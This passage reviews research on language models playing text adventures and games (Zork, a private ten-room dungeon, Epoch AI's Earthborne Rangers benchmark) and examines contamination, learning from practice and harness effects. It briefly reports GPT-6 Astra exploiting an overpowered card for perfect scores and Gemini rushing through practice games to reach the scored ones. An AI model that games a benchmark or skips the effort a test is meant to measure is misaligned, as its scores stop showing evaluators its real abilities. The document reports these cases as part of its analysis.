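The first explanation probably accounts for some of the failures. In Gerrits's runs, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that the maze "has a specific solution", then talked about trying directions systematically. It could recall that a solution existed, but apparently not the solution itself. ChatGPT's invented walkthrough in 2023 was an earlier example of the same problem.

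The Affinelayer test put the solution in the prompt, but most models still failed because they had trouble using it. A guide works only while the player's situation matches the one it describes, and Gemini's extra leaflet was enough to create a mismatch. The player then has to notice the mismatch, work out its cause and return to a point where the instructions work again.

Zork also contains some randomness, so even a perfectly remembered list of commands can fail, and the player has to read each reply and adapt. People do this almost without thinking, for instance by attacking the troll again after a miss. A model that loses its place in a list of commands may do worse than one that has no list and reads the room description.

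A low score can't show that a model has never read the solution, because many models in the Affinelayer test played badly even with a full guide in front of them. This weakens Gerrits's inference that poor play is a sign of little or no contamination, though Gerrits grants that the models may have seen walkthroughs.

### Do these models lack metacognition?

Gerrits concludes that the models have very little metacognition, which means monitoring one's own thinking, such as by noticing that a strategy isn't working. ChatGPT, for example, returned to the mailbox it had already emptied and tried to open it again, and it spent long stretches repeating similar commands. Gerrits also concludes that larger models or more training data probably won't fix the problem.

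In the best example, Claude Opus 4.5 was carrying too much to climb the chimney. It dropped the painting and a bag, climbed up with its sword and lantern, and set out to deposit its treasures in the trophy case. On the way, it noted that it had only the sword. It then opened the trap door and went down to fetch the treasures, and the door crashed shut behind it, as it had earlier in the game. Claude could have left the sword behind and carried the painting up.

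Another, weaker example comes from the maze, where Claude planned to drop objects to mark its path. This is the traditional way to map the maze. Gerrits considers it unnecessary, because the chat history already records the route, and doubts that a person would do it. But the history alone doesn't tell the player which of several identical rooms they are in. Claude did make a mistake in one run, when it used its lantern as a marker and later entered a dark area without it.

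Some of Gerrits's own evidence suggests otherwise. Claude was the only model that ever gave up, and it did so when it appeared to be going in circles. To do that, it had to recognize that it was stuck, which is a form of metacognition, but it couldn't find a better plan.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a clearer sign of self-monitoring in a small custom game described in *Testing Fable 5 on Text Adventure Games*. When the model found that a doorway it had believed closed was open, it wrote, "This contradicts my model significantly," and on the next turn it correctly explained why. That game's harness asked the model to keep a list of hypotheses and reflect before acting. Gerrits's prompt asked for only a command, so a model not using a thinking mode had nowhere to write such a thought.

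A harness can also cause behavior that looks like poor self-monitoring by the model. In the Affinelayer test, o3-pro at first kept repeating the same command. The tester found that a filter on the model's commands was confusing it, and the repetition mostly stopped when the tester removed the filter.

Ending a run at death makes models harder to compare. Gerrits notes that the models that got further were more likely to be killed, while ChatGPT, which was stuck, survived for many more moves. The rule therefore cut short some of the better runs and left no way to see whether those models had learned from dying. TextQuests avoided this problem by letting models return to an earlier step.

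Gerrits argues that human players at any level would not keep trying things that had already failed, but did not test any human players. Aiken's newcomers got no further in their hour than most models, though the post doesn't say how often they repeated themselves. *Evaluating LLMs Playing Text Adventures* scored models on early achievements in several games and expected that a skilled person might also get zero under such tight limits. People often look around for a while before making progress. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability, and repeated commands are better evidence only if people repeat themselves less than models do.

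The claim that extended thinking doesn't help also conflicts with other results. Phan and colleagues found that models that did more reasoning generally got further in TextQuests, up to a point. In the Affinelayer test, o3 died fairly early and kept restarting, while o3-pro, the same model with more thinking, scored 222 points. Each had only one run, so luck could explain much of that difference. But Gerrits's comparison is also small and covers only one model.

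Gerrits's last piece of evidence is that models repeated mistakes from one run to the next, even though they had access to their earlier chats. It isn't clear that they looked at those chats, and the prompt didn't tell them to. *Meta-TTL* (2026) tested a system that does review earlier attempts. A model played the text game *Balances* six times, for up to 50 steps each, and a second agent wrote advice between games. The second agent first suggested adding a coin to a pair of scales. When the player followed this advice exactly and it failed, the second agent dropped the idea instead of rewording it. The score rose from 10 in the first game to 25 in the sixth.

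However, agents need more than a record of past games to keep improving. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several methods over 50 attempts at each of three Jericho games. The method in its title was competitive within 10 to 15 attempts, and its lead then kept growing. Methods that stored memories of earlier play stopped improving early, because the agents relied on familiar patterns and explored less. So Gerrits may be right that models don't make good use of their past games on their own, but the right kind of review can help them do so.

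*BenchTrace* (2026) tests reflection more directly. It gives a model the full record of a game an agent played, including the final score. The model judges whether the agent could have done better, then identifies what went wrong from categories such as an unexplored direction or ignored feedback from the game. If a model repeats a failed command while playing but spots the same mistake in a transcript, it can recognize the problem but has trouble either noticing it at the right moment or acting on what it notices.

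The Zork evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Gerrits's. These models often failed to change tactics that weren't working, as Claude clearly did on its trip to the trophy case. The runs don't show how much of this was due to the models rather than the prompt and the rules. Gerrits concedes some of this, noting that the examples are illustrations rather than a systematic count and that the findings raise questions about reasoning without settling them.

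### Models released since April 2026

Nobody seems to have published a Zork score for any model released after April 2026. In July, *Testing Fable 5* reported that a search had found no score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and suggested that cost might be the reason.

Shortly after Gerrits's test, *Agentic AI gets lost* tested ChatGPT's agent mode, which can operate a web browser, rather than a named new model. The agent was given an online copy of Zork and told to "play to win". In ten attempts it scored at most 40 points. It made valid moves without an apparent goal, and it also had to deal with pop-up advertisements on the page.

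The best evidence about newer models comes from a different game, NetHack, a dungeon game that runs in a terminal and draws its map with letters and symbols. Its levels change with every new game, so no fixed list of commands can solve it. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won in September 2026, on its third attempt, after 37,140 game turns. In January, Kenny had watched earlier models struggle with the game.

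GPT-6 Astra wrote its own harness, kept its memory in files and could consult NetHack's source code, so its win is weak evidence of how it would score under Gerrits's rules. But Kenny had chosen NetHack because models could explain its dangers and then fail to act on that knowledge. Many models had the same trouble with the Zork guide. GPT-6 Astra overcame it for long enough to win NetHack, which is a much longer game than Zork, so the failures in Gerrits's runs probably don't reflect a permanent limit of language models.

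## An unpublished ten-room dungeon, solved in August 2026

A high score on *Zork I* doesn't show how much of the game a model worked out and how much it remembered. To avoid this problem, Derek James, who writes about AI on Substack, wrote a small new game in April 2026. No model that James tried could finish it until August, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did, according to *My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5* (2026).

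The game is set in a dungeon of ten rooms. In *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited*, a post from June, James counts eight objects that the player can carry and eleven fixed ones to read or operate. The player has to find a brass, a silver and a gold key and open three locks with them to get out.

A perfect game takes 48 steps. The best models were already doing well in ScienceWorld, where solutions are nearly as long, so the dungeon's length doesn't explain why models kept failing.

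### The crank and the rotating room

The hardest puzzle involves a room that rotates. It has two openings, and the player can pass only where an opening lines up with a doorway in the next room. The crank that turns it is two rooms away and has no handle. From James's accounts of play, the foyer is south of the rotating room, the crank seems to be west of the foyer, and the handle is in the room to the east. To get from the foyer into the rotating room, the player has to:

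1. fetch the handle from the eastern room,
2. carry it back through the foyer and fit it to the crank,
3. turn the crank until the south marker on a wall diagram changes from red to green,
4. return to the foyer and go north through a doorway that was closed before.

In the crank room, the only signs of a change are the diagram and a grinding sound through the walls. The player has to walk away, notice an open doorway somewhere else, and connect it with something they did several steps earlier.

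A second difficulty is that the diagram shows directions as seen from the rotating room, so a green south marker means the player can go north from the foyer. Earlier models often located both rooms correctly but still inferred that the two openings had to face the same way. The map tests of 2023 and 2024 included a simpler version of this problem, in which models had to reverse a move.

Getting through once proves little, because a player can do it by luck. If the crank moves the room by a quarter turn, an opening faces south in two of the four positions, so a player who turns the crank at random has an even chance of opening the way from the foyer. James saw some models get through this way. But the player has to turn the room again later to reach other parts of the dungeon, and is less likely to get lucky every time.

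Each key has its own puzzle. The brass key is in a container outlined in glowing moss, which the player can see only after putting out the torch. To get the silver key, the player must use a magnifying glass to focus light on a panel, and to get the gold key, the player must ring a bell near a secret compartment.

### A harness that makes the model form hypotheses

James kept adding to the harness over the four months, usually to fix a weakness that had shown up in play. By August, the harness recorded a history of actions and gave the model a map, a list of hypotheses and a causal diagram, all of which the model could edit. Before each action, the model had to consider what would be most informative about its current hypotheses. Afterwards, it could add, revise, confirm or discard hypotheses.

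The causal diagram links causes to effects. For example, in a game James described in *Testing Fable 5 on Text Adventure Games*, Claude Fable 5 linked the crank's third position to the open arch on the north side of the foyer. Its evidence was that the arch was open for the first time and had been closed when the crank was in positions 1 and 4.

None of this reveals what the crank does. But unlike a person starting an adventure game, a player who has to fill in a causal diagram is constantly reminded to ask what each mechanism affects, which is what they need to work out in this puzzle.

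### From April to August

After a first round in April, James reported in June that models "still suck" at the game.

| Reported in | Model | At the rotating room | Finished the dungeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Several, up to Claude Opus 4.8 | Rarely understood the crank, sometimes got through by luck | No |
| July | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Explained the crank but left it out of the causal diagram | No |
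| July and August | Claude Fable 5 | Worked it out in two of three trials | No |
| August | Claude Opus 5 | Worked it out | Yes, in 76 steps |

The models James tested by June failed in several ways. Some thought they were supposed to change the wall diagram. Others thought the crank opened exits in the crank room itself. When a model did connect the crank with the rotating room, it almost always took a green south marker to mean that it could go south from wherever it was standing. James had the models describe the world from an outsider's point of view, but this didn't help.

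James wondered whether the cause was that language models learn by predicting the next word, or that their training data lacked examples of this kind of problem. Later models have solved the puzzle, and they presumably learned in the same basic way, so the first explanation now looks weaker.

Fable 5 missed the June round because Anthropic had withdrawn it, as *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes. In July, James reported a single trial to avoid spending hundreds of dollars on a hobby. The figure of two successes in three comes from the August post.

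The harness changed along with the models, so better models may not account for all of the progress in the table. James's June description of the harness doesn't mention a causal diagram, which first appears in July. The diagram might help explain why Sonnet 4.6, from a cheaper line of models than Opus 4.8, understood the crank when Opus 4.8 apparently hadn't. James then modified the harness again for Fable 5 to make more use of the model's internal reasoning.

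### What Opus 5 tried

Opus 5 first turned the crank until the east marker was green. It guessed that the crank rotated the foyer and walked east to check, but found nothing changed, so it dropped the idea.

Its second guess was that the crank opened the gold lock, beyond the eastern room, when the south marker was green. It turned the crank to south and went to look, adding in its notes that the trip "also re-checks whether the north arch changed." The lock was still closed, so it dropped that guess too. On its way back through the foyer, it noticed that the north passage was open and corrected its causal diagram.

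Opus 5 had therefore chosen the right setting for the wrong reason. If the crank room is west of the foyer, Opus 5 had also already walked past the open arch once without noticing. But it had planned a trip that could reveal an effect it didn't expect, and it recognised the effect when it saw it. In June, James had said that models struggled with both.

Opus 5 had more trouble with the magnifying glass. It formed three wrong hypotheses and spent seven steps on failed attempts, a quarter of the 28 steps it used beyond the minimum. At one point it put down the lantern, whose light it needed to focus with the glass, and almost left it behind, but went back for it.

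James found all this familiar from playing such games, which usually involved several wrong ideas per puzzle. But that is a recollection, and James reports no results from human players, so it is unknown whether 76 steps is good for a newcomer.

### How much one success proves

Opus 5 could have opened the rotating room by luck, but luck is a poor explanation for finishing the whole dungeon in 76 steps. The run is good evidence that Opus 5, with this harness, can solve a game of this kind. It gives little evidence of how often Opus 5 would succeed, because James doesn't say how many times it played. The complaint in June was that no model could "reliably" connect a cause with an effect elsewhere, and one finished game doesn't establish reliability.

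Fable 5's two successes in three trials leave just as much room for doubt. If a model works out the rotating room with probability p in each trial, its chance of at least two successes in three is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

With p at 0.25, that comes to about 16 percent. A model that usually fails could easily have produced this result.

The harness is the other uncertainty. James made "a couple of tweaks" to it the night before the success and doesn't say what they were, but they could have mattered a good deal. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) had agents play 20 new text games repeatedly and recorded each agent's best scores on a scale adjusted to make the games comparable. Opus 5's average score ranged from 50.7 to 74.5, depending on the harness. To separate the model's contribution from the harness's, James would have to run Opus 4.8 with the August harness and Opus 5 with an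 older one.

After the success, James first checked whether hints or solutions had leaked from one part of the system to another. James found no leaks, but did the check alone and doesn't describe how.

Information about the game could also have reached Opus 5 from outside the system. The game was private, but James had been writing publicly about the crank since April, and the June post explains what a green south marker means. A model that had read those posts, in training or online, would have had a large hint. Opus 5's mistakes are the best evidence that it hadn't read them. It thought the crank opened the gold lock, which a player who knew the answer would have had no reason to think. James similarly says that a solution at the first attempt would have been suspicious. This evidence is weaker for the other puzzles, since a model could recall part of a solution and still get the rest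 wrong.

### What a new game can show

A success in an unpublished game is much stronger evidence of ability than a success in *Zork I*. A failure is weaker evidence, because the puzzle might be unfair or broken and only the designer has checked it. Opus 5's win shows that a model could solve the dungeon from the information given to the player, which makes the failures before August more likely to reflect the models and their harness than a flaw in the game.

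*GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models know about games before playing them. Leading models answered questions about *Pokémon Red* almost perfectly, but got less than 30 percent right on how to advance through two little-documented, fan-made Pokémon games. An agent the researchers built failed to obtain its first Pokémon in either fan-made game. Unfamiliarity was probably not the only cause, because the agent had to read the screen, and models had trouble doing that in well-known games too.

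Knowing about a game doesn't guarantee playing it well. *FlashAdventure* (2025) asked two models ten questions about particular situations in adventure games. Three of GPT-4o's answers contained signs of prior knowledge or invented details, and none of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did, yet Claude played better. In one case GPT-4o knew what to do but failed to do it. Testing models on a new game avoids having to guess how much prior knowledge affected their play.

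James doesn't report asking Opus 5 about the game before it played, which would have been an easy check. *OmniGameArena* (2026) ran a similar check on 12 newly built games with graphics, showing models screenshots to see whether they recognised a game or could describe how it worked. The check matters less for a dungeon that nobody else had, though it might have shown whether Opus 5 had any information about James's posts.

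New games also allow a fairer comparison with people, because neither the models nor the people have played them before. In the games by Li and colleagues, the five best human players had an average best score of 75.1, about the same as Opus 5 with its most effective harness, and the top player reached 84.3. These top scores are weak evidence of how a typical player would do.

A new game can still rely on common knowledge that a language model already has, such as the fact that a magnifying glass can concentrate light. Li and colleagues went further by writing rules that contradict common sense. In one of their games, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to a promotion and working hard doesn't help, which a player can learn only from the game's replies. Changing the facts of a famous game, as zork-bench can, is a compromise between the two approaches.

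The main drawback of a private game is that it is small. One person can write ten rooms, but can't easily write a game as large as NetHack, which Kenny used to test whether a model could keep applying what it knew. A 48-step dungeon can only test this over a much shorter stretch of play.

The dungeon is also no longer secret, because James's August post explains every puzzle in it, and a future model may have read the solution. James considered adding rooms or randomizing the paths but saw little reason to continue, and has retired the test. Epoch AI, by contrast, hides even the name of the game in its *Mystery Game Puzzles*, a set of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known board-style game, so that developers can't prepare for it.

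## Earthborne Rangers, a test of learning from repeated play

James's dungeon tests what a model can work out in one sitting, and a player who has solved it has little left to learn. People usually get better at a game with practice. To find out whether models do, the research group Epoch AI had them play the board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that leading models played no better after 30 attempts than at the start. By October, newer models were gaining two to five objectives out of 21 from practice.

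### The game and the rules of the test

In Earthborne Rangers, the player explores a wilderness, deals with the creatures and obstacles there, and completes missions. Nearly everything happens on cards, so a program can present the game in text. Models act by calling software tools instead of typing sentences, so they don't have to struggle with a parser. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the game makes a good test because it is too obscure for models to have memorized, needs little spatial reasoning and rewards long-term planning.

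A full campaign covers 20 to 25 in-game days. The test, EBR-bench, uses only the first five, which take an experienced person two to four hours. In each playthrough of those five days, the player can complete up to 21 objectives, which are missions, rewards, or notable events in the story. The model has to discover the objectives for itself.

In the current version, a run consists of ten playthroughs. The first eight are practice, and the run's score is the better of the last two. The model is told this at the start, so it can try something out in a practice game even if it might lose.

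The prompt contains a short version of the rulebook, and the model can open the full rules, look up cards, consult a map and keep notes in a folder. The history grows so fast that the harness has to summarize it several times in each playthrough. The model can therefore use a lesson from the second playthrough in the ninth only if the lesson is still in the summaries or in its notes.

### Flat scores in July

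The July version used runs of 10 or 30 playthroughs and averaged the scores from the last fifth of each run. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each played the 30-playthrough version. Their scores stayed roughly level throughout and far below the 20 objectives that one experienced player had reached.

Epoch AI guessed that a new player would complete between zero and eight objectives at the first attempt, probably toward the lower end, and that the models' first games were better than many inexperienced people's would be. Recent models scored somewhat higher than those from a year before, but only because their first games were better. Even that improvement was uncertain, since the older GPT-5.2 may have been about as good as GPT-5.5.

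At that stage each model had only one to three runs. A run of 30 playthroughs would still have shown a steep improvement, but variation between individual games could easily have hidden a gain of about one objective.

In playthroughs 21 to 24, near the end of its practice, Gemini ended each game as quickly as it could to reach the six that counted. It gave up four chances to learn, though it may not have lost much, judging by its earlier scores.

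### How fatigue shortens the day

Tactically, the models were weakest at managing fatigue, the game's version of damage. Each point of fatigue moves a card from the top of the player's deck to a separate pile, and the day ends when the deck is empty. The deck is therefore the player's health, remaining time and supply of cards. Experts use few resources to deal with a threatening creature before they pursue an objective. The models often went straight for the objective, took the fatigue and left useful cards unplayed.

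Epoch AI measured the average fatigue per round and how many rounds that allows in a day. The last column shows that number multiplied by five, because a playthrough lasts five days.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day | Rounds in five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | 15 | 75 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 | 39 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 | 27 |

The figures fit a simple formula. A deck has 24 cards, and if a player uses up one card each round (presumably by drawing it) and loses f more to fatigue, then

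rounds per day = 24 / (1 + f)

For the two models, that gives 24 / 3.1, or about 7.7.

Because fatigue is in the denominator, each card saved adds more rounds as play improves. Cutting fatigue from 3.5 to 2.1 cards a round adds 2.4 rounds to the day, while a similar reduction from 2.1 to 0.6 adds 7.3. The models were roughly halfway from random play to expert play in the fatigue they took, but only a quarter of the way in the number of rounds they had.

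By the same arithmetic, a little learning might not show in the score. A model that cut its fatigue from 2.1 to 1.8 would gain less than one round a day, which might not be enough for another objective. But the models' fatigue didn't fall with practice either, so they weren't getting better at tactics without it showing in the score.

### One deck, again and again

The player builds a new 24-card deck before each playthrough, and this is the most important choice of the game. Epoch AI estimates that the strongest deck might allow twice the score of the weakest. The player chooses one of four backgrounds, one of four specialties and one of two roles, which gives 32 broad types of deck.

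Every model spent at least half of its practice games on a single type, and at least one never tried another. Newer models didn't try more types. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many as Opus 4.8 did.

A rough calculation shows what this could cost. Suppose that eight of the 32 types are strong and that a player picks types at random without repeating any. The chance of having tried at least one strong type is then:

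| Types tried | Chance of including a strong one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 4 | 70% |
| 8 | 93% |

Models can read the cards and guess which ones work well together, so they don't choose at random. Keeping one deck also has an advantage, because a player who changes decks every game has trouble telling a bad deck from bad luck. But with 24 practice games, a model had time to try several decks and then settle on one.

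In September, Epoch AI added a second harness to see whether several agents would explore more widely than one. A head agent can play the games itself or hand them to as many as four subagents, which can play at the same time. No agent can start the scored playthroughs until all the practice games are over. These runs are a side experiment, and the leaderboard uses single agents.

### Advice from an experienced player

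If models write poor notes, someone else could write good ones for them. Epoch AI tried this in July with a guide containing all the tactical and strategic advice that one experienced player could think of. The guide raised scores by 2 to 3.5 objectives, depending on the model, but scores stayed well below the expert's 20.

The July report called this gain modest, given that the guide amounted to an answer key. The comparison separates the ability to write down a lesson from the ability to apply it. Models that can't follow an expert's notes wouldn't get far with excellent notes of their own. In TextQuests, too, models given the hint booklets still missed many checkpoints.

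But the first guide was less of an answer key than the report suggested. Later that month, Epoch AI replaced it with one that recommended a specific deck and listed the steps to a high score, which produced a larger gain. The weak response to the first guide was therefore partly due to the guide itself. General advice such as keeping fatigue low still leaves the player to work out how to do so each round.

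### Thirteen people and up to 60 hours each

The expert's near-perfect score came from one person looking back on one recent game. To get a proper human baseline, Epoch AI recruited 15 people between mid-July and mid-August 2026 from the personal and professional contacts of the test's creators. The recruits had varying experience with games in general and with this one.

The human players used a private website that ran the same game engine and showed the game as text, with a few conveniences such as boxes around the card information. They had nearly the same information as the models and were asked not to search the internet. Like the models, they had ten playthroughs, of which the last two were scored. They could stop sooner if they announced beforehand that their next two games would be the scored ones, which kept them from picking their best games afterwards.

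The pay was $30 an hour for up to 60 hours. A score of 10 or more earned a 25 percent bonus, and 15 or more earned another 25 percent. Someone who used all 60 hours and scored 15 would have earned $2,700. The rules described 10 objectives as "better than AI", which suggests that models were still below that level in July.

Two people dropped out early. Of the other 13, the best completed all 21 objectives.

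Few studies of models and games have a human baseline this careful. Aiken's newcomers played Zork for an hour, and the SmartPlay baseline came from three people who knew the games very well. Still, the median here is only the seventh-best of 13 scores. These 13 people were willing to spend up to 60 hours on a difficult board game, and some already knew it, so their median is probably higher than that of randomly chosen newcomers. The difference is probably larger if the two who left had been doing badly.

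### GPT-6 Astra and the banned card

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The card let a player avoid much of the work of managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. The figure for perfect scores comes from *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's profile of a researcher who co-wrote the reports on the test.

Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called this "a creative way to break" the benchmark, but the best human player had used the same card, and Epoch AI considers the approach legitimate. Earlier models had also played the card but had not made full use of it. Discovering its value is arguably the kind of learning the test was built to detect. But a player who has discovered it no longer needs most of the other skills, so a perfect score is weak evidence of those skills.

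On September 22, Epoch AI banned the card, removing it from the game and the reference material. It then replaced the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 with results from the new version. GPT-6 Astra's published score also comes from a run without the card. Experiments on several other strong models found no significant effect from the ban, as one would expect if they had never used the card much.

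In early December, Epoch AI reported that frontier models had averaged above the median human since GPT-6 Astra's release and had occasionally matched the best human. It didn't specify whether the models achieved those top results with or without the card. The top human score dates from before the ban, so a model playing under the current rules faces a harder task than that person did.

The leaderboard also mixes results from several versions of the test. Older models played with the card, and some of them have the better result from two compaction settings. The oldest scores are averages over the final playthroughs, whereas newer ones take the better of two. That change alone raises a score. If a model's results follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of s, the better of two games is on average

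s / √π ≈ 0.56s

above the mean. With a standard deviation of two objectives (an invented figure), a model would gain about 1.1 objectives without playing any better. The oldest results are recognizable because they have no error bars.

### Measuring what practice adds

A model can score high in the last two playthroughs because it learned from earlier ones or because it played well from the start. Both may have contributed to the recent rise in scores. Chen (2026) reports in *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* that, within months, models went from barely winning Slay the Spire, another card game, to winning more than 90 percent of games at the easiest setting.

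Epoch AI separates the two with a learning score. Each model also plays a short run of only two playthroughs, in which both count and it has to score as high as possible immediately. For a model,

learning score = best of the last two games in a long run − best of two games in a short run

People can't forget the game and start again, so their learning score has to come from a single run:

learning score = best of the last two games − best of the first two games

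The two formulas can give different answers for the same player. Here is an invented example:

| Run | First two scores | Last two scores |
|---|---|---|
| Short run, where both games count | 5 and 6 | |
| Long run, where the first eight are practice | 2 and 3 | 8 and 7 |

The player's gain is 8 − 6 = 2 objectives under the formula for models and 8 − 3 = 5 under the formula for people. The three extra objectives appear only because the player spent the opening practice games exploring and didn't try to score. Epoch AI acknowledges that its method may inflate the human figures. It found no one in the transcripts who treated the first games as if they didn't count, and it expects that first scores would have been low anyway in a game this hard to learn. Even so, a learning score of five may not reflect the same amount of learning in a person as in a model.

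At the end of July, models' learning scores were close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one experimental setting, and other frontier models had gained between two and three.

The standard is now five runs per setting. If scores vary with a standard deviation of two objectives, as in the earlier example, the formula used for Gerrits's Zork runs gives a learning score a standard error of about 1.3. On that assumption, a gain of five is far too large to be luck. A gain of two in any one model could be luck, but gains of that size in several models are harder to dismiss. The gain of five is also the highest of several results, and the highest result in a group tends to be slightly inflated by luck. If the setting allowed the powerful card, some of the gain could have come from discovering it.

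Contamination is less of a worry for the learning score than for an ordinary score. A model that had read about the game, perhaps in the July report with its explanation of fatigue and decks, would do better in both the short and long runs, which would tend to leave its learning score unchanged or lower it. Strong players also have less room to improve because there are only 21 objectives, so a model that scores 17 in the short run can gain at most four.

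### The audit

Epoch AI hired Generality Labs, an independent organization that audits benchmarks, to examine the first version of the test. Epoch says that Generality Labs, in its July 31 review, found no particular flaws in the tasks and praised the game as "extremely well constructed". Generality Labs also found a bug in the game engine, which was fixed on August 27, after both the July report and the human baseline.

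The auditors were more critical of EBR-bench as a test of learning. They found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with anecdotes instead of long-term strategies. They argued that the set-up made this worse by giving the models too little help. The table lists their suggestions and what Epoch did about them.

| Suggestion | Epoch's response |
|---|---|
| Run the test without notes or without compaction, to isolate their effect | Added the short runs as an approximation |
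| Make agents reorganize their notes regularly | Declined, because keeping good notes is part of the ability it wants to measure |
| Allow many more playthroughs | Tried 18, then stopped because the extra games cost a lot and had little effect |
| Warn agents before compaction, and compact between games | Declined, because coping with compaction is also part of the ability |
| Use one method of compaction for all models | Declined, because people would normally use each company's own method |

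The first response is only a partial answer, because a model in a short run still has its notes and still goes through compaction. The learning score therefore can't show which of the two preserved the lessons. It does show what the extra practice adds, since a model in a short run has at most one finished game to learn from. Removing notes entirely might make a model lose track of its current game, since each playthrough includes several compactions.

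The replies on note-taking make sense if the question is how models behave when people use them with little extra software, but less so if it is whether a model can learn at all. People can remember an earlier game without keeping notes. Epoch AI grants much of this and says that EBR-bench probably doesn't measure the upper limit of what models can learn.

### When to compact

Compaction measurably affected some models. In August, Epoch AI compared triggering it at 250,000 tokens with triggering it at about 90 percent of the context window, which was usually 880,000 tokens for GPT models and around 950,000 for the others.

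| Model | Effect of the lower threshold, in percentage points | In objectives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 | +0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 | −2.5 |

GPT-5.5 did much better when the harness discarded old text sooner, possibly because a long history of finished games distracts a model from the current game. In TextQuests, models repeated themselves more as the history grew. Claude Fable 5 apparently made good use of the extra text. Fable models now run at the higher threshold for discarding text, and all other models run at the lower one.

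The difference of 2.8 objectives for GPT-5.5 is about as large as the gain from the first strategy guide. A reader who saw only one of the two settings could badly misjudge the model. But the threshold can't explain the flat scores in July, because those runs used the 250,000-token setting, which was better for both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

### Was the July conclusion wrong?

The conclusion has held up for the models available at the time. At the end of July, Epoch AI moved to at least ten runs per model and introduced the short runs for comparison, and still found no sign of learning. A study of other games had a similar result. Yingying Guo and colleagues had 32 students play three competitive games, 709 matches in all, and compared them with four AI agents designed to improve through experience. They measured how players chose their moves instead of who won (Fukai 2026, *Guo ら*). Most students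 moved from taking the largest immediate gain to thinking ahead, and 29 of the 32 improved on the measure for their game. The agents' improvements were brief and inconsistent. Guo and colleagues concluded that the agents reflected on their play but couldn't turn their reflections into lasting changes in how they played.

Within about three months, the July title was out of date as a statement about AI in general. Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives, which is nearly a quarter of all the points in the game. GPT-6 Astra also showed signs of quick learning in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, where it needed fewer actions than the human baseline, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

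The July report had allowed for this, warning that its researchers might have missed a straightforward way to get better play, though brief trials with code execution and with the coding tools Claude Code and Codex had produced no significant improvement. It also suggested that models were limited by what their training covered and that focused training could probably raise their scores. The later results fit that explanation but don't confirm it, because a model could have improved by getting better at learning in general or by training on similar games.

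The set-up accounts for some of the change, though probably a small part. Since late August, the prompt has stated more clearly that the model must discover the 21 objectives for itself, which may encourage it to explore. But Epoch turned down most of the help the auditors proposed, and newer models still learned with the same kind of notes folder and frequent compaction. Those conditions may still have been too hard for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which might have learned something if the harness had made them reorganize their notes. Rerunning those two models with the current prompt, and again with the harness forcing them to reorganize their notes, would show how much of July's result was due to the set-up.

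## How memory, search and spending limits change a model's score

In Epoch AI's board-game test, compacting the history sooner raised GPT-5.5's score by almost three objectives out of 21. Other changes to a harness have raised scores much more. A search procedure raised GPT-3.5's score in *Zork I* from zero to almost 49 points, and giving GPT-6 Astra a better record of its own play raised its score in a set of puzzle games from 62.7 to 99.9 percent. Under a spending limit, a cheap model can also outscore an expensive one that gets more done per step.

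### Trying out commands before choosing one

A player who saves the game can try a risky command, see what happens and go back. *Monte Carlo Planning with Large Language Model for Text-Based Game Agents* (Shi, Fang and Chen, 2025) describes MC-DML, a program that does this hundreds of times with GPT-3.5 before each real command. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used by the Go program AlphaGo, which estimates how good a move is by playing on from it many times and averaging the results.

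To choose one command, the program works as follows:

1. It saves the game and gets Jericho's list of the commands that would have an effect.
2. It asks GPT-3.5 which command is most worth exploring and reads off the probability that the model gives to each.
3. It picks a command, then another, and so on until it picks one that it hasn't yet tried in that situation.
4. From there it plays on with random commands until it reaches a depth limit of 10 to 30 steps.
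5. It adds up the points, counting later ones for less, and updates the average value of each command it picked on the way.
6. If the player died, GPT-3.5 reads the record of the attempt and writes one sentence of advice, which goes into its prompt for later attempts.
7. It reloads the saved game and starts again.

After 50 attempts for every command on the list, the program enters the command with the highest average value in the real game.

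In step 3, it picks the command for which this sum is largest:

Q + C × p × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the command's average value so far, and p is the probability GPT-3.5 gives it. N is the number of attempts that have reached the situation, and n is the number that picked this command. C, usually 50, sets how much weight p gets. If p is 0.22 and 3 of 16 attempts have picked the command, the second part of the sum is 50 × 0.22 × 4 / 4, or 11. Once 54 of 100 attempts have picked it, that part falls to 50 × 0.22 × 10 / 55, or 2. GPT-3.5's probabilities therefore guide the early attempts, and the results of play matter more later.

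The trap door in Zork's living room shows why the advice matters. Going down earns points quickly, but a player without a light soon dies in the dark. Taking the lantern earns nothing at first. The search gave the two commands these average values:

| Command | Without advice from past deaths | With the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Open the trap door | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| Take the lantern | 12.7 | 14.3 |

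Without the advice, the program got no further than opening the trap door. With the advice, it took the lantern in 252 of the 350 attempts, and the player in the real game also took it.

### How much of the score comes from the search

The next table compares the results of the search to those of GPT-3.5 playing alone, choosing from the same list of commands. The column for trained programs gives the best result in each game among eight programs that learned by playing, two of which also used tree search.

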